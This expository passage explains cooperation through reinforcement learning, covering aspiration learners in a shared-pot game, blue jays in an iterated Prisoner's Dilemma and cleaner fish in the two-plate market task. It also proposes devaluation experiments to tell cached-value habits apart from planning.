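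Suppose four players of the shared-pot game have one unit each and aspire to a payoff of 1.2.

| Number of others who contributed | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A player who contributed is satisfied only if at least two others did too, and then becomes more likely to contribute again. A player who kept the unit is satisfied if at least one other player contributed, and then becomes more likely to keep it again. An observer would therefore see a moody cooperator, who responds to others' cooperation by cooperating more after contributing and less after keeping the unit, even though the player has no information about what anyone else did.

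This learner has no cached values, and repetition alone doesn't strengthen its choices. Ezaki and colleagues' simulations show that such learning can produce the pattern, but people who watch and respond to the others' contributions could produce it too. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by showing players false payoffs that don't match what the others gave, then checking whether the players follow the payoffs or the contributions.

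### Blue jays and cleaner fish

Observers tend to underestimate how often others act from habit. Gershman and colleagues showed people a map on which someone repeatedly took the same route home until a shortcut opened. After seeing the route eight times, 86 per cent still predicted that the person would take the shortcut. Yet in studies of virtual mazes, most people who had followed a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that opened. An animal that cooperates may similarly seem to have a strategy when it is only repeating what has worked.

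In *Discounting and reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffrey Stevens tested whether blue jays can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played for food. Earlier experiments had mostly failed, perhaps because animals care so much about immediate food that they take the larger reward for defecting. In some conditions, the researchers therefore let the food pile up in a transparent box over several rounds before the jay could eat it, so that the extra food from defecting no longer came sooner than the food from continued cooperation. The jay's partner either always defected or played tit-for-tat, copying the jay's previous choice. The jays kept cooperating only when the food accumulated and the partner played tit-for-tat.

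A Q-learner would also need both conditions, because it learns to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner only if it gives later rewards enough weight. But a planner with the same preferences would make the same choices. So the experiment shows what cooperation between jays depends on, but not whether the jays predicted their partner's response or had only learned which move tends to be followed by more food.

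In 1995 Clements and Stephens had jays play a game in which cooperating gave a jay more food whatever its partner did, and the jays cooperated. When the researchers changed the payoffs to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the jays switched to defecting. They had evidently not formed a habit strong enough to survive the change. But a model-free learner would have switched too, because the jays received the new amounts of food as they played.

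Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. Some clients live nearby and will wait, while others are passing through and leave if the cleaner serves another client first. The *market task* reproduces this choice in the laboratory with two plates of the same food. The experimenter removes the "visitor" plate if the cleaner eats from the "resident" plate first, so the cleaner can eat from both only by starting with the visitor plate. In a 2012 comparison, adult cleaners did better on this task than capuchins, chimpanzees and orang-utans.

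A Q-learner can solve the two-plate task without a model of why the visitor plate disappears. Suppose each plate is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, and ignore later trials. Eating from the resident plate first has a value of 1, because the visitor plate is then removed. Eating from the visitor plate first earns 1 and leaves the resident plate, so it has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If γ were 0, both choices would have a value of 1 and the learner would have no preference.

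Andrés Quiñones and colleagues used models of this kind in 2020 to find what a cleaner needs in order to learn the task. It must learn about combinations of clients, because a visitor and a resident together call for a different choice than either client alone would suggest. It must also account for later consequences, either by estimating long-run reward or by experiencing a client's departure as a punishment. A cleaner that meets both requirements can serve visitors promptly using cached values alone. Like the peaceful agents in Gathering, it is collecting food, and observers describe the result as cooperation.

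In these models, cleaners can manage with cached values, and a devaluation test could show whether real cleaners rely on them. The experimenter would hide a different food behind each plate, train the fish until it reliably chose the visitor plate first, and then, away from the plates, make it averse to the visitor plate's food. When the experimenter presented the plates again without food, a planner would choose the resident plate first, because it would expect the visitor plate to lead to the food it now dislikes and only then to the food it likes. A Q-learner would still choose the visitor plate first. A control group would learn an aversion to a third food that neither plate had provided.

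Testing the jays would require one more change to the original experiment, in which both moves earned the same food. A jay that no longer wanted that food would have no reason to make either move. The experimenter could instead reward mutual cooperation with one food and every other result with another, then devalue the first. If the jay kept cooperating in a test where neither food was given, its cooperation would meet the definition of a habit.

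That would still not show whether the habit was a cached value. To test that, the experimenter could again vary the reward while keeping practice equal, by giving the jay two partners, one more rewarding than the other. If the jay relies on cached values, it should persist longer with the more rewarding partner after devaluation.
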